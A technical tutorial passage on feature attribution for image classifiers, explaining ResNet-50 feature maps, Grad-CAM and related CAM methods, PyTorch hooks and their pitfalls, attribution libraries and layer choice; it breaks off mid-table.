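# Feature attribution for image classifiers using hooks on intermediate feature maps

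## Feature maps, class scores and attribution maps

An image classifier is a model that scores a picture for every class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "school bus". Feature attribution is the attempt to divide the credit for one of those scores among the parts of the picture. The result is usually an attribution map, or heatmap, which is an image-shaped array whose values are high where the picture supported the score and low elsewhere. One use of these maps is debugging. For example, a model that labels ducks correctly may be responding to the water around them, and you couldn't tell this from the scores alone.

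Many attribution tools use a classifier's feature maps, the stacks of small intermediate images it computes before producing class scores. Frameworks such as PyTorch let a user attach a function, called a hook, to a chosen layer. The framework runs the hook whenever the computation reaches that layer, and the hook can copy the layer's output. The attribution method then combines the copied values into a heatmap.

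ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, is a good running example because its last steps are simple enough to follow by hand. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the design, and torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, provides trained copies. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the default copy has 25,557,032 parameters and ranks the right class first for about 81% of pictures in ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1000 classes. The standard preparation resizes a picture to 232 pixels and crops it to the central 224 by 224, so nothing outside that crop can affect a score or appear in a heatmap.

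### From pixels to feature maps

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a small block of weights, called a kernel, that slides across the grids. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum becomes one value in a new grid, called a feature map. Since the kernel keeps the same weights at every position, the map records how strongly one pattern, such as a diagonal edge, is present at each place.

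A layer has many kernels, and each produces its own feature map, called a channel. A single value in a map is an activation, though people also use the word for a layer's whole output.

The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 kernels. Each covers 7×7 pixels in all three colours, so it has 147 weights. The kernels move two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), so the maps they produce measure 112×112 instead of 224×224. Kernels in later layers cover all the channels of the previous layer, so their channels respond to combinations of earlier patterns. Between convolutions, the network rescales the values and applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

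After the first layer, a pooling step keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window and halves the grid again, to 56×56. The next 16 blocks are grouped into four stages. Each block runs its input through three convolutions and adds the result to the input, or to a linearly resized copy of it where the shapes differ. A ReLU follows the addition, so the maps at the end of a stage contain no negative values. The second, third and fourth stages each begin by halving the grid and have twice as many channels as the stage before. He et al. paired these changes to keep the computation per layer about the same.

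These are the maps at the end of each stage for a 224×224 picture, with the layer names from PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*:

| Stage | Channels | Size of each map | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 256 | 56×56 | 4 | 35 |
| layer2 | 512 | 28×28 | 8 | 91 |
| layer3 | 1024 | 14×14 | 16 | 267 |
| layer4 | 2048 | 7×7 | 32 | 427 |

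The receptive field in the last column is the region of the input image that can influence one position in a feature map. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for its width r in a network whose layers have kernel widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

A kernel of width k reaches k − 1 positions beyond a single one, and each of those positions is worth as many pixels as the product of all the strides before it. The 7×7 kernel therefore gives a field of 7 pixels. Pooling adds 2 × 2 and brings it to 11. Each of the three 3×3 convolutions in layer1 adds 2 × 4, which makes 35. By the end of the network a single 3×3 convolution adds 64 pixels. (Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50. Torchvision's version comes to 427 because it takes its strides at a slightly different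 point inside the blocks.)

The 427-pixel receptive field is wider than the image, so each position in the 7×7 grid can depend on pixels outside its own 32-pixel tile. A heatmap laid over a photograph can easily give the false impression that the network processed each tile separately.

### From the last maps to a class score

The network averages each of the 2048 final maps over its 49 positions. A single linear layer then computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1000 classes. To get a class's logit, it multiplies each average by that class's weight for the map, sums the products, and adds a constant.

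Torchvision's classifiers return logits. To get probabilities, the user applies softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise because its own logit went up or because the others went down, so a heatmap for the probability may differ from a heatmap for the logit.

The averaging also discards location. The 2048 averages don't indicate whether a pattern was at the top left or the bottom right, so a method for locating the evidence has to use the maps from before the averaging.

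### Forward pass, backward pass, gradient and batch

A forward pass is one run of the network from pixels to logits. The network computes every feature map for an image during this pass, and most frameworks discard the maps they no longer need, so a tool has to save them with a hook.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes very slightly. Suppose the weight connecting a channel in ResNet-50's last feature maps to the class "beagle" is 0.49. Raising one of the channel's 49 activations by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/49, and so raises the beagle logit by 0.01. The gradient is therefore 0.01 at all 49 positions. In earlier layers the gradient varies by position and by image, because a ReLU blocks small changes when its input is negative.

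One backward pass computes all these gradients. It starts with a 1 at the chosen logit and a 0 at the other 999, then works back through the layers using the chain rule. The gradient for a layer has the same shape as the layer's output, with one number per activation. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, but attribution leaves the weights unchanged, and the pass only has to go back as far as the layer of interest, called the target layer.

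A batch is a group of images that the network processes together for speed. PyTorch stores it as an array of shape (B, C, H, W), where B is the number of images, C is the number of channels, and H and W are the height and width. For a batch of eight images, the output of layer4 has shape 8×2048×7×7. The images do not affect each other in evaluation mode, but in training mode the rescaling step uses averages over the whole batch, so each image's output depends on the others.

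Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a backward pass to measure how much of a receptive field influences the output. They set the gradient at a layer's output to 1 at the central position and 0 everywhere else, then propagated it back to the pixels. Pixels near the centre of the field had much larger gradients than pixels near its edge, because many more paths lead from central pixels to the output. The gradients fell off roughly as a bell curve. In their analysis, the width of the influential region grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows linearly.

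They also trained a residual network with 16 blocks to label street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels across, but the influential region was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. The network and task were different, so these figures do not carry over exactly to ResNet-50, but they make it reasonable to expect that a position in the 7×7 grid depends mostly on the part of the picture around it. Laying a heatmap over a photograph relies on this assumption.

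Even then, the alignment is approximate. By the formulas of Araujo and colleagues, the receptive fields of the seven columns in layer4 are centred at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192. Stretching the 7×7 grid evenly over the image puts the middle of the first column near pixel 16. The displayed map is therefore shifted about half a cell right and half a cell down from the receptive fields it represents.

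### Activation, attribution and effect

People read three different claims off these pictures, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A feature map shows where a channel responded, regardless of which class the user is asking about. If a channel responds to fur, its map is bright wherever there is fur, even if the channel's weight for that class is zero or negative.

An attribution map shows which locations supported a given score, according to some rule for assigning credit. A different score gives a different map, even though the feature maps are the same. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with a photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlights the round upper part, and the map for "palace", from the same forward pass, highlights the flat lower part.

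Neither a feature map nor an attribution map shows by itself how the score would change if the picture were different. Finding that out requires changing the picture and running the network again, even when the attribution rule is exact. In ResNet-50, one can split a logit exactly into 49 shares, one for each position in the last feature maps, plus a constant. But painting over the part of the picture under one position does not simply subtract that position's share. The paint also changes activations at other positions whose receptive fields overlap it, and it adds something new to the picture.

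Another problem is that gradients measure local sensitivity, but not necessarily causal contribution (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). Suppose a toy score equals the number of visible ears, up to a maximum of 1. When two ears are visible, slightly fading either one doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero. Yet hiding both ears lowers the score from 1 to 0.

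Attribution and effect can still agree closely. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared its gradient-based heatmaps for a photograph of a cat and a dog with maps made by covering patches of the picture and recording the score, and found the two very similar. Faithfulness tests measure how often such agreement holds.

### From the 2016 class activation map to today's methods

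The class activation map of Zhou and colleagues (2016) is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, with the weights taken from the final linear layer. It works only if the network ends in averaging and one linear layer. ResNet-50 does, but Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain older networks, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Grad-CAM removed that restriction by computing the weights from gradients, so it needs no retraining. Eshghi and colleagues review 57 later methods. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. They mask the image or remove feature maps and measure the effect on the score, which takes many more forward passes. LayerCAM and others use earlier layers for finer detail. Some methods are designed for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The most recent work uses large pretrained models such as CLIP, where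 the score being explained depends on the wording of a text prompt. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps are not interchangeable, because the methods measure different things.

### What a hook can do

A hook can read or change activations and gradients. Nearly every CAM-family method that works on an already trained network uses some combination of these operations.

Hooks can read activations during the forward pass and gradients during the backward pass. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* documents a hook that attaches to every layer at once. Its function receives the layer, its input and its output, and may return a modified output. If it returns nothing, the output is unchanged. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_full_backward_hook* describes a function that receives the gradients for a layer's inputs and outputs, and can return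 a replacement for the input gradients.

Reading activations is enough to display feature maps or to compute the original class activation map, since the class weights are in the final layer. Grad-CAM also needs to read gradients. Changing activations makes it possible to set one channel to zero, continue the forward pass, and measure how far the logit falls. This measures the effect of altering the network's internal state rather than the picture. Methods such as guided backpropagation change the gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU to get a sharper image, so the result is no longer the gradient of the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided backpropagation images for "cat" and "dog" in their photograph were almost the same.

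## Registering hooks and reading a layer's output

PyTorch represents each layer as an object called a module, which can contain other modules. In ResNet-50, the whole network is a module. It contains layer4, a module made up of three blocks, and each block contains its own convolutions. A user can attach a hook to any of these modules.

### What happens when PyTorch runs a module

Whoever writes a module puts its computation in a method named `forward()`. Users don't normally call this method. They write `model(image)`, which runs another method, `__call__`, and `__call__` runs `forward()` along with any hooks. The source code of PyTorch does this in five steps:

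1. Run the forward pre-hooks, which can read or replace the inputs.
2. If the module has backward hooks, pass the inputs through a function that leaves their values alone but gives PyTorch a place to catch their gradients later.
3. Run `forward()`.
4. Run the forward hooks, which can read or replace the output.
5. If the module has backward hooks, pass the output through a gradient-catching function as well.

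When there are no hooks at all, PyTorch skips straight to `forward()`.

*PyTorch hooks Part 2*, an older note on PyTorch's developer forum, describes PyTorch as capturing a module's outputs before running its forward hooks. PyTorch now runs the forward hooks first. The difference only matters if a forward hook replaces the output of a module that also has a backward hook, in which case the backward hook now gets the gradient for the replacement.

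Forward hooks on the same module run in registration order, and each one receives whatever the previous one returned. A hook that should record the final output therefore has to be registered last.

### Signatures and returned values

| Hook | Registered with | Signature | If the function returns a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pre-hook | `module.register_forward_pre_hook` | `hook(module, args)` | it replaces the input |
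| Forward hook | `module.register_forward_hook` | `hook(module, args, output)` | it replaces the output |
| Full backward hook | `module.register_full_backward_hook` | `hook(module, grad_input, grad_output)` | it replaces `grad_input` |
| Tensor hook | `tensor.register_hook` | `hook(grad)` | it replaces the gradient |

`grad_input` and `grad_output` are tuples because a module can have several inputs and outputs. For a hook on layer4, `grad_output[0]` is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to layer4's feature maps, which Grad-CAM uses. `grad_input[0]` is the gradient with respect to the maps from layer3.

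A forward hook's `args` contains only positional arguments, so it is an empty tuple if the network's code passes the layer its input by keyword. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` adds the keyword arguments to its signature, just before `output`.

It's easy to return a value by accident. A Python lambda returns whatever its expression evaluates to, so this hook does more than it seems to:

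```python
lambda module, args, output: captured.setdefault("maps", output.detach())
```

The hook both stores the maps and returns them, so a detached copy (one cut off from the backward pass) replaces the layer's output. The logits for the first image are correct, but no gradient gets past this layer. For the second image, the logits are also wrong, because `setdefault` keeps the value it already has and returns the first image's maps, which the network then classifies. An ordinary function with no `return` statement avoids both problems.

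A module hook that catches gradients stays in place for every later pass, but a tensor hook belongs to a single tensor, and each forward pass creates new tensors. The user therefore has to attach a tensor hook again after every forward pass, at any point before the backward pass, as a reply in the forum thread *Should backward hook be registered before forward pass?* explains.

### Why the old backward hook often gave the wrong gradient

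Older Grad-CAM code often uses `register_backward_hook`, which PyTorch has deprecated. The hook function takes the same arguments as a full backward hook, but the `grad_input` it receives is often wrong.

During a forward pass, PyTorch builds a graph with a node for each operation, and the backward pass works through this graph in reverse. The old hook attached to the node that produced the module's output and reported gradients only for that node's inputs and outputs. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, this works for a convolution, which is a single node, but fails for a linear layer because it consists of several.

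The error is large in a ResNet block because the block ends with a ReLU, and the old hook reports the gradient at that ReLU's input as if it were the gradient at the block's input, three convolutions earlier. In the first block of layer4, the reported gradient even has the wrong shape: 2048×7×7, when the block's input is 1024×14×14.

The deprecated hook usually gave the correct `grad_output`. According to the same forum reply, for a module that returns one tensor, it is essentially a hook on that tensor. Grad-CAM only uses `grad_output`, so a lot of old Grad-CAM code still produces correct gradients. Code that reads `grad_input` is much more suspect.

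Full backward hooks solve the problem by using the two gradient-catching functions in steps 2 and 5. Each adds a node at the edge of the module, so the hook receives gradients with respect to the module's actual inputs and outputs, however many operations lie between them.

### Capturing one layer for one image

A layer's name is its path through the nested modules. This loop prints every name in a loaded model:

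```python
for name, module in model.named_modules():
    print(name, type(module).__name__)
```

Bhaskhar (2020), in *Intermediate Activations*, uses `model.layer3[0].downsample[1]` as an example of a deeply nested layer. Its name as a string is `layer3.0.downsample.1`.

The listing below captures the final feature maps of ResNet-50 and their gradients for the top-scoring class:

```python
import torch
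from PIL import Image
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights

weights = ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT
model = resnet50(weights=weights).eval()
picture = Image.open("beagle.jpg").convert("RGB")
image = weights.transforms()(picture).unsqueeze(0)   # (1, 3, 224, 224)

captured = {}

def save_gradient(grad):
    captured["grads"] = grad.detach().clone()

def save_maps(module, args, output):
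    captured["maps"] = output.detach().clone()
    output.register_hook(save_gradient)

layer = model.get_submodule("layer4")                # find it by name
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(save_maps)      # register
try:
    logits = model(image)                            # run forward
    k = logits[0].argmax().item()
    logits[0, k].backward()                          # run backward
finally:
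    handle.remove()                                  # remove

maps, grads = captured["maps"], captured["grads"]    # (1, 2048, 7, 7)
```

The forward hook copies the maps and then registers a tensor hook on the layer's output. The tensor hook runs when the backward pass reaches that output. The `finally` line removes the forward hook even if the code in between raises an error.

ResNet-50 applies only average pooling and a linear layer to the captured maps, so the result can be checked. Averaging the maps and applying the linear layer should give back the logits, and each gradient should equal the class's weight for that channel divided by 49.

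```python
with torch.no_grad():
    rebuilt = model.fc(maps.mean(dim=(2, 3)))
    print(torch.allclose(rebuilt, logits, atol=1e-4))
    expected = model.fc.weight[k] / 49
    print(torch.allclose(grads[0, :, 0, 0], expected, atol=1e-6))
```

Both lines should print `True`. The check takes a second and catches most of the mistakes described below, at least for this layer. Earlier layers have no such check, so it's worth getting the code to work on layer4 before moving the hook.

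`backward()` also computes gradients for all 25.6 million weights and stores them on the model, which takes about 100 MB. Each call adds new gradients to the stored ones, which would distort the next training step unless they are cleared. `torch.autograd.grad(logits[0, k], output)` returns only the gradient for the layer's output and doesn't backpropagate any further. To use it, the hook has to keep the original `output` as well as the detached copy.

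### Hooks that never run

A module's `__call__` runs its hooks, so calling `forward()` directly skips them. This only affects hooks on that module. `model.forward(image)` still triggers a hook on layer4, because ResNet's code calls layer4 in the normal way, but `model.layer4.forward(x)` does not. In a fresh script, the skipped hook results in a missing dictionary key, but in a notebook the error may go unnoticed because the dictionary still holds the maps from the last image that worked. Emptying the dictionary before each run makes the error visible.

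A mistake that is harder to spot appears in the forum thread *Gradient of the output wrt activation*. The user's model had a separate method, `get_activations()`, that ran the image through the convolutional layers again. The user attached a tensor hook to the result and ran the backward pass from the logits, but the hook never ran. Although the activation values were correct, they came from a second computation that the logits didn't depend on. Attaching the hook to the tensor inside `forward()` fixed the problem.

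Some operations have no module to attach a hook to. torchextractor, a small library that captures layers by name, gives the example of ReLU, which a network can apply as a module, `nn.ReLU()`, or as a plain function, `F.relu`. Hooks can only capture the module. Additions and reshapes usually have no module either. In ResNet-50, no name in `named_modules()` corresponds to the addition at the end of each block.

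The sum often goes straight into a ReLU module, so a forward pre-hook on that ReLU can still read it as an input. The hook has to copy the value immediately because the ReLU then overwrites it.

### Stored maps that change after capture

Many networks use in-place ReLUs, which save memory by writing their result over their input. A hook that stores a layer's output without copying it stores only a reference to that memory. If the next layer is an in-place ReLU, the stored tensor will contain the ReLU's output after the forward pass.

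If a convolution's captured output has no negative values, that is a sign that an in-place ReLU has overwritten it. This happens at every convolution in VGG networks, an older design in which each convolution feeds directly into an in-place ReLU. ResNet-50 has a rescaling layer between the convolution and the ReLU, so the ReLU overwrites the rescaling layer's output instead.

In-place operations change the output of `bn3`, the last rescaling layer in each ResNet block, even more. The block adds its own input to that output and then applies a ReLU, both in place, so a reference stored at `bn3` ends up holding the output of the whole block. The stored tensor has the right shape and the heatmap looks plausible, so the error is easy to miss.

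Calling `detach()` doesn't help, because the detached tensor shares its memory with the original. Bhaskhar's listing stores `output.detach()`, which is safe for the layers in that example but would give wrong values at `bn1`. `clone()` makes a real copy. Moving a tensor from a GPU to main memory also makes a copy, but calling `.cpu()` on a tensor that is already there does nothing. Code that stores `output.detach().cpu()` can therefore be correct when the model runs on a GPU but wrong when it runs on a CPU.

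Full backward hooks raise an error on in-place layers instead. The functions that catch the gradients return views (tensors that share another tensor's memory), and PyTorch forbids changing these particular views in place because that would lead to incorrect gradients. In the thread *Get RuntimeError when using `register_full_backward_hook`*, the message begins "Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view and is being modified inplace". Replacing the in-place ReLU with an ordinary one (`model.features[15] = nn.ReLU()`) solved the problem. This wouldn't be enough for a full backward hook on `bn3`, because the in-place addition would still trigger the error.

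### One module used several times

Each block in ResNet-50 contains one ReLU module, which it applies three times, so a hook on that module runs three times per image. If the hook saves to a fixed dictionary key, each call overwrites the one before, leaving only the third output.

In the last block of layer4, the first two ReLU calls produce 512 channels and the third produces 2048, so you can tell from the channel count which output the hook kept. You can't tell this way in ResNet-18, because each block calls its ReLU twice and both outputs have the same shape.

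torchextractor keeps only the latest output by default, and its documentation shows how to append each output to a list instead. With lists, the order needs some care. The backward pass goes through the network in reverse, so the gradients for the three calls arrive as third, second, first. Pairing the two lists by position would match the first call's maps with the third call's gradients.

### Missing gradients

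Inside a `torch.no_grad()` block, PyTorch doesn't record the operations that a backward pass needs. Forward hooks still work, so this is the right setting for reading only feature maps. But calling `backward()` raises a "does not require grad" error, and the listing above would fail earlier, when `save_maps` tries to register the tensor hook. The user in the thread about `register_full_backward_hook` made this mistake by wrapping the code in `no_grad` while trying to capture gradients.

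Frozen weights can cause the same errors even without `no_grad`. If every weight has `requires_grad=False`, which is common when reusing a trained network, and the image doesn't require gradients either, PyTorch records no operations for the backward pass. Calling `image.requires_grad_(True)` before the forward pass fixes this, and the weights can stay frozen.

A gradient can also be missing because the user requests it with respect to a detached copy of the layer's output. The copy is fine for display, but the logits don't depend on it, so `torch.autograd.grad` needs the original tensor.

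### Hooks left in place

Every registration call returns a handle, and the hook remains active until someone calls `handle.remove()`. In a notebook, running the same cell twice registers the hook twice. If the hook appends to a list, each image's output appears twice. If it writes to a dictionary, the second copy replaces the first, so the duplicate hook is easy to miss even though it repeats the work.

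Memory is the more serious problem. A leftover hook that keeps appending outputs will eventually fill the GPU's memory. This happens much faster if the hook doesn't call `detach()`, because each output then keeps in memory everything PyTorch saved for the backward pass up to that layer. The usual symptom is a loop that runs well for a few hundred images and then stops with an out-of-memory error.

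A context manager is a convenient way to remove a hook, because its cleanup code runs at the end of the `with` block even after an error. fastai, a library built on PyTorch, provides a `Hook` class that works this way and stores the captured output in `hook.stored`.

### Compiled and multi-GPU models

`torch.compile` turns a model into faster code, but early versions ignored hooks. *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023) describes the current behaviour. Hooks installed before compiling and left unchanged should work. By default, the compiled model doesn't detect hooks added or removed afterwards, so a new hook may never run and a removed one may keep running. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` makes PyTorch check for changes and recompile, which makes the model somewhat slower.

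Compilation can also change when backward hooks run. A compiled section of the network produces all its gradients together, so the hooks for a series of layers may all run at the end of the section instead of one by one. Constable's page, last updated in January 2026, still has a reminder to confirm whether backward hooks work. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.14 that September, so anyone who relies on backward hooks in compiled code may want to check the current documentation.

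If the compiler has trouble with the code inside a hook, marking the hook with `@torch._dynamo.disable` makes PyTorch run it uncompiled. A user in the thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins* found that this worked, and a reply called it reasonable. For most attribution work, it's simpler to compute heatmaps on the original model, since `torch.compile(model)` returns a new wrapper that shares the original's weights and leaves the original usable.

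With several GPUs, the saved feature maps may cover only part of the batch. PyTorch's `DataParallel` splits a batch between the GPUs and runs a copy of the model on each. The hook runs once per GPU, and a fixed dictionary key keeps only the last result to arrive. A batch of eight images on two GPUs might therefore give maps of shape 4×2048×7×7. Including `output.device` in the key saves each GPU's output separately. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, uses its `device_ids` setting to recombine the outputs in order.

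### How four libraries capture maps and gradients

Most people who want a heatmap use an existing library, and the libraries handle these problems in different ways.

TorchCAM puts a forward hook on each target layer, and that hook puts a tensor hook on the layer's output. A code comment in *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient* (Fernandez, 2020) calls this a trick to avoid issues with in-place operations. It works because a tensor hook doesn't wrap the output in a protected view, so the next layer can modify it in place. The code listing earlier in this section uses the same approach.

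The trick only protects the gradients, though. If a convolution feeds an in-place ReLU and the tool stores the convolution's output without copying it, the stored activations come from after the ReLU and the gradients from before it. The tensor hook itself can also fail. In the forum thread *Unexpected hook behavior with 3D tensor and inplace operation*, a user put a tensor hook on a linear layer's output and then added another tensor to that output in place. The hook ran when the input had two dimensions, but not when it had three, probably because the three-dimensional output was a view, and PyTorch rewrites a view's history when it is changed in place. Convolutional feature maps don't usually have this problem, but vision transformers routinely pass three-dimensional tensors through linear layers.

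TorchCAM's hooks have an on/off flag, which is useful when running ordinary predictions under `no_grad`. A tensor hook can't attach to an output that doesn't require gradients, so leaving the hooks on raises an error. The code also adds a new handle to its list for every target layer on every forward pass. Handles are small, but a long-running program should remove or disable the extractor when it isn't needed.

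pytorch-grad-cam takes the same route, and a comment in its code cites the same PyTorch bug report as the reason. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, includes a class based on it, which keeps the activations, gradients and handles in three lists. The class also accepts a function for reshaping what it captures, which transformers need.

MONAI, a medical imaging library, uses module hooks to get gradients. The MONAI (2020) version finds layers by name, warns if a name doesn't exist, and reads `grad_output[0]` from the old backward hook, which usually reported that value correctly. It doesn't keep the hook handles, so there is no simple way to remove the hooks later. More recent MONAI code uses full backward hooks on PyTorch 1.8 and later, and first turns off the target layer's own in-place setting. This works when the target layer is an in-place ReLU, but not when it is a convolution followed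 by an in-place ReLU.

Captum's `LayerGradCam` manages the hooks itself. The user passes in the model, the layer, the images and the class, and Captum runs the forward pass and returns the attribution. One helper function collects the layer's activations and gradients. Setting `attribute_to_layer_input=True` selects the layer's input instead of its output, which gives access to some values that no module outputs. `LayerActivation` returns only the feature maps, accepts a list of layers and runs under `no_grad`.

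| Library | Choosing the layer | Gradients | Forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | module | tensor hook on the layer's output | run by the library |
| TorchCAM | module or name | tensor hook on the layer's output | run by the user |
| MONAI | name | full backward hook | run by the library |
| Captum | module | `torch.autograd.grad` | run by the library |

With TorchCAM, the user creates the extractor, runs the model, and then passes the scores to the extractor. This saves a forward pass in a program that needs the predictions anyway. The other designs make it harder to get the order of steps wrong.

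### Getting feature maps without hooks

The most direct alternative is to edit the model's `forward()` so that it also returns the maps. This works well for a model you wrote yourself, but for a downloaded model it means maintaining a copy of someone else's code.

Another approach is to build a shorter network from the original layers. `nn.Sequential(*list(model.children())[:-2])` gives ResNet-50 without its averaging and linear layers, so its output is the final feature maps. Bhaskhar notes that this only works for networks that are a simple chain of modules, and that it can't reach a layer inside a block. This approach also drops any operation that isn't a module. Rebuilding all of ResNet-50 this way would leave out the step that flattens the averages, so the linear layer would fail with a shape error.

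PyTorch's *Feature Extraction in TorchVision using Torch FX* (2021) describes a more general tool in Torchvision. A tracer steps through the model's `forward()` with a stand-in for the image and records each operation as a node in a graph. The user names the nodes to return. The tool makes those the outputs, deletes everything after the last one, and converts the graph back into a normal PyTorch module.

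```python
from torchvision.models.feature_extraction import create_feature_extractor

extractor = create_feature_extractor(model, return_nodes=["layer4", "fc"])
out = extractor(image)
k = out["fc"][0].argmax().item()
grads = torch.autograd.grad(out["fc"][0, k], out["layer4"])[0]
```

The list has to include `fc`, the final linear layer, because with `layer4` alone the extractor would stop at that layer and produce no logit to differentiate.

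Graph-based extraction solves two of the problems with hooks. Every operation has a node, so the addition at the end of a block is available by name, and each use of a shared module gets its own name. For example, the three ReLU calls in ResNet-50's last block are `layer4.2.relu`, `layer4.2.relu_1` and `layer4.2.relu_2`. `get_graph_node_names(model)` lists all the node names. A shortened name such as `layer4` selects the last node whose name starts that way.

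An extractor can also save a lot of time when the user only wants early maps. An extractor for layer1 stops after three of the sixteen blocks, while hooks still require the whole forward pass to run.

In-place ReLUs remain a problem because the extractor runs the same ReLU modules as the original model. If the user requests both `layer4.2.bn1` and `fc`, the ReLU after `layer4.2.bn1` overwrites that layer's output before the extractor returns it. If the user requests only `layer4.2.bn1`, the tool deletes that ReLU, so the output isn't overwritten.

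The main limitation is the tracing. A fixed graph can't represent code whose path depends on the values in a tensor, and the tracer also fails on `assert` statements and on in-place changes to part of a tensor. The user can often tell the tracer to treat the problem module as a single node, but if the maps of interest are inside that module, someone has to rewrite the code or go back to hooks.

PyTorch's article also says that hooks don't work well with TorchScript, an older format for exporting models. This matters less today. According to *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*, changes in Python 3.14 broke TorchScript, and AI-Radar reports that PyTorch 2.10 deprecated it in favour of `torch.export`.

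Hooks are usually the better choice for looking at a few images. They work on almost any uncompiled model, take a few lines of code, and can change activations as well as read them. Graph-based extraction is better for processing a large collection of images with a standard torchvision model, or for reading the output of an operation that has no module.

Keras, the other widely used framework, makes something like graph-based extraction the normal method. A Keras model built with the functional interface already stores the graph connecting its layers, so there is nothing to trace. The user creates a second model with the same input and an extra output:

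```python
layer = model.get_layer("conv5_block3_out")
sub_model = keras.Model(model.inputs, [layer.output, model.output])
maps, scores = sub_model(image)
```

The two models share their weights, so this uses almost no extra memory. To get gradients in Keras on TensorFlow, a user puts the last line inside a `tf.GradientTape` block, which records the operations for a backward pass. The method doesn't work on models that define their computation in ordinary Python code, because these models have no stored graph.

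Keras differs from PyTorch in two ways that can cause mistakes for people used to PyTorch. Keras normally puts the channels last, so the final maps of its ResNet-50 have shape 1×7×7×2048, and code that averages over the last two dimensions will mix up channels and positions without raising an error. The ready-made Keras classifiers also apply softmax by default. Unless the user loads the network with `classifier_activation=None`, `scores` contains probabilities, and the gradients are taken of a probability instead of a logit.

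## Choosing the layer and the score to explain

The first code listing in the previous section captured the output of layer4 and ran the backward pass from the highest logit. A different layer or score would have produced a different heatmap. The layer determines which features can appear in the map and how precisely they can be located, while the score determines what those features are supposed to explain, such as a high beagle logit or the choice of beagle over basset hound.

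### Late layers and early layers

Most people use the last layer that still has a spatial grid. Its channels tend to respond to things that distinguish the classes, such as faces or wheels, but in ResNet-50 its neighbouring positions are 32 input pixels apart. In layer1 they are 4 pixels apart, but the channels respond mostly to edges and textures.

Grad-CAM works especially poorly on early layers because it gives each channel one weight for the whole image. A channel that responds to vertical edges is active on both a dog and the fence behind it, so a single weight highlights both. LayerCAM works better on early layers because it weights each position separately.

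The page for the pytorch-grad-cam library, PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists these common choices:

| Model | Target layer |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | `model.layer4[-1]` |
| VGG, DenseNet-161, MobileNet | `model.features[-1]` |
| MnasNet | `model.layers[-1]` |
| Faster R-CNN (an object detector) | `model.backbone` |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | `model.blocks[-1].norm1` |
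| Swin (a vision transformer) | `model.layers[-1].blocks[-1].norm1` |

The two transformer names follow timm, another library of vision models. These layers are starting points, and for some of them a nearby layer works better. For example, in torchvision's VGG networks, `features[-1]` is a pooling layer with a 7×7 grid, but the ReLU just before it, `features[-2]`, has the same channels on a 14×14 grid.

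The phrase "the last convolutional layer" is common in papers but ambiguous. In ResNet-50, the last convolution is `layer4.2.conv3`. The block adds its input after this convolution, so a map made from `conv3` leaves out that input's contribution. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compared Grad-CAM maps from the last convolution with maps from just before the pooling step on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Hiding the highlighted areas lowered ResNet-50's confidence by an average of 38.4% for the last convolution and 43.8% for the position just before pooling.

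The difference was larger for Swin. Most methods did no better than random channel weights at `norm1`, the layer in the table, but clearly outperformed them at the final normalisation layer.

### Combining layers with RefineCAM

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, proposed a way to get fine detail and class information in one map. Their method, RefineCAM, computes a heatmap M for the same class at a chosen layer l and at each deeper layer on a list that ends at layer N. It enlarges all the maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

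Rₗ = Mₗ × Mₗ₊₁ × … × M_N

It then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the maps from the four stages of ResNet-50 have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 at a pixel on a dog's ear, and 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 at a pixel on a fence. Multiplying the maps gives 0.58 for the ear and 0.01 for the fence, so the fence almost disappears even though it was as bright as the ear in layer1. Averaging the maps, which pytorch-grad-cam does when given several layers, would leave the fence at 0.45. But if one deep map misses part of the object, multiplying by the earlier maps can't restore it.

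Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 random ImageNet images, starting from the shallowest stage of each of four models. They scored the maps with ARCC, which combines a perturbation test with measures of how compact and stable a map is. Higher is better, and each cell gives the score before and after refinement:

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
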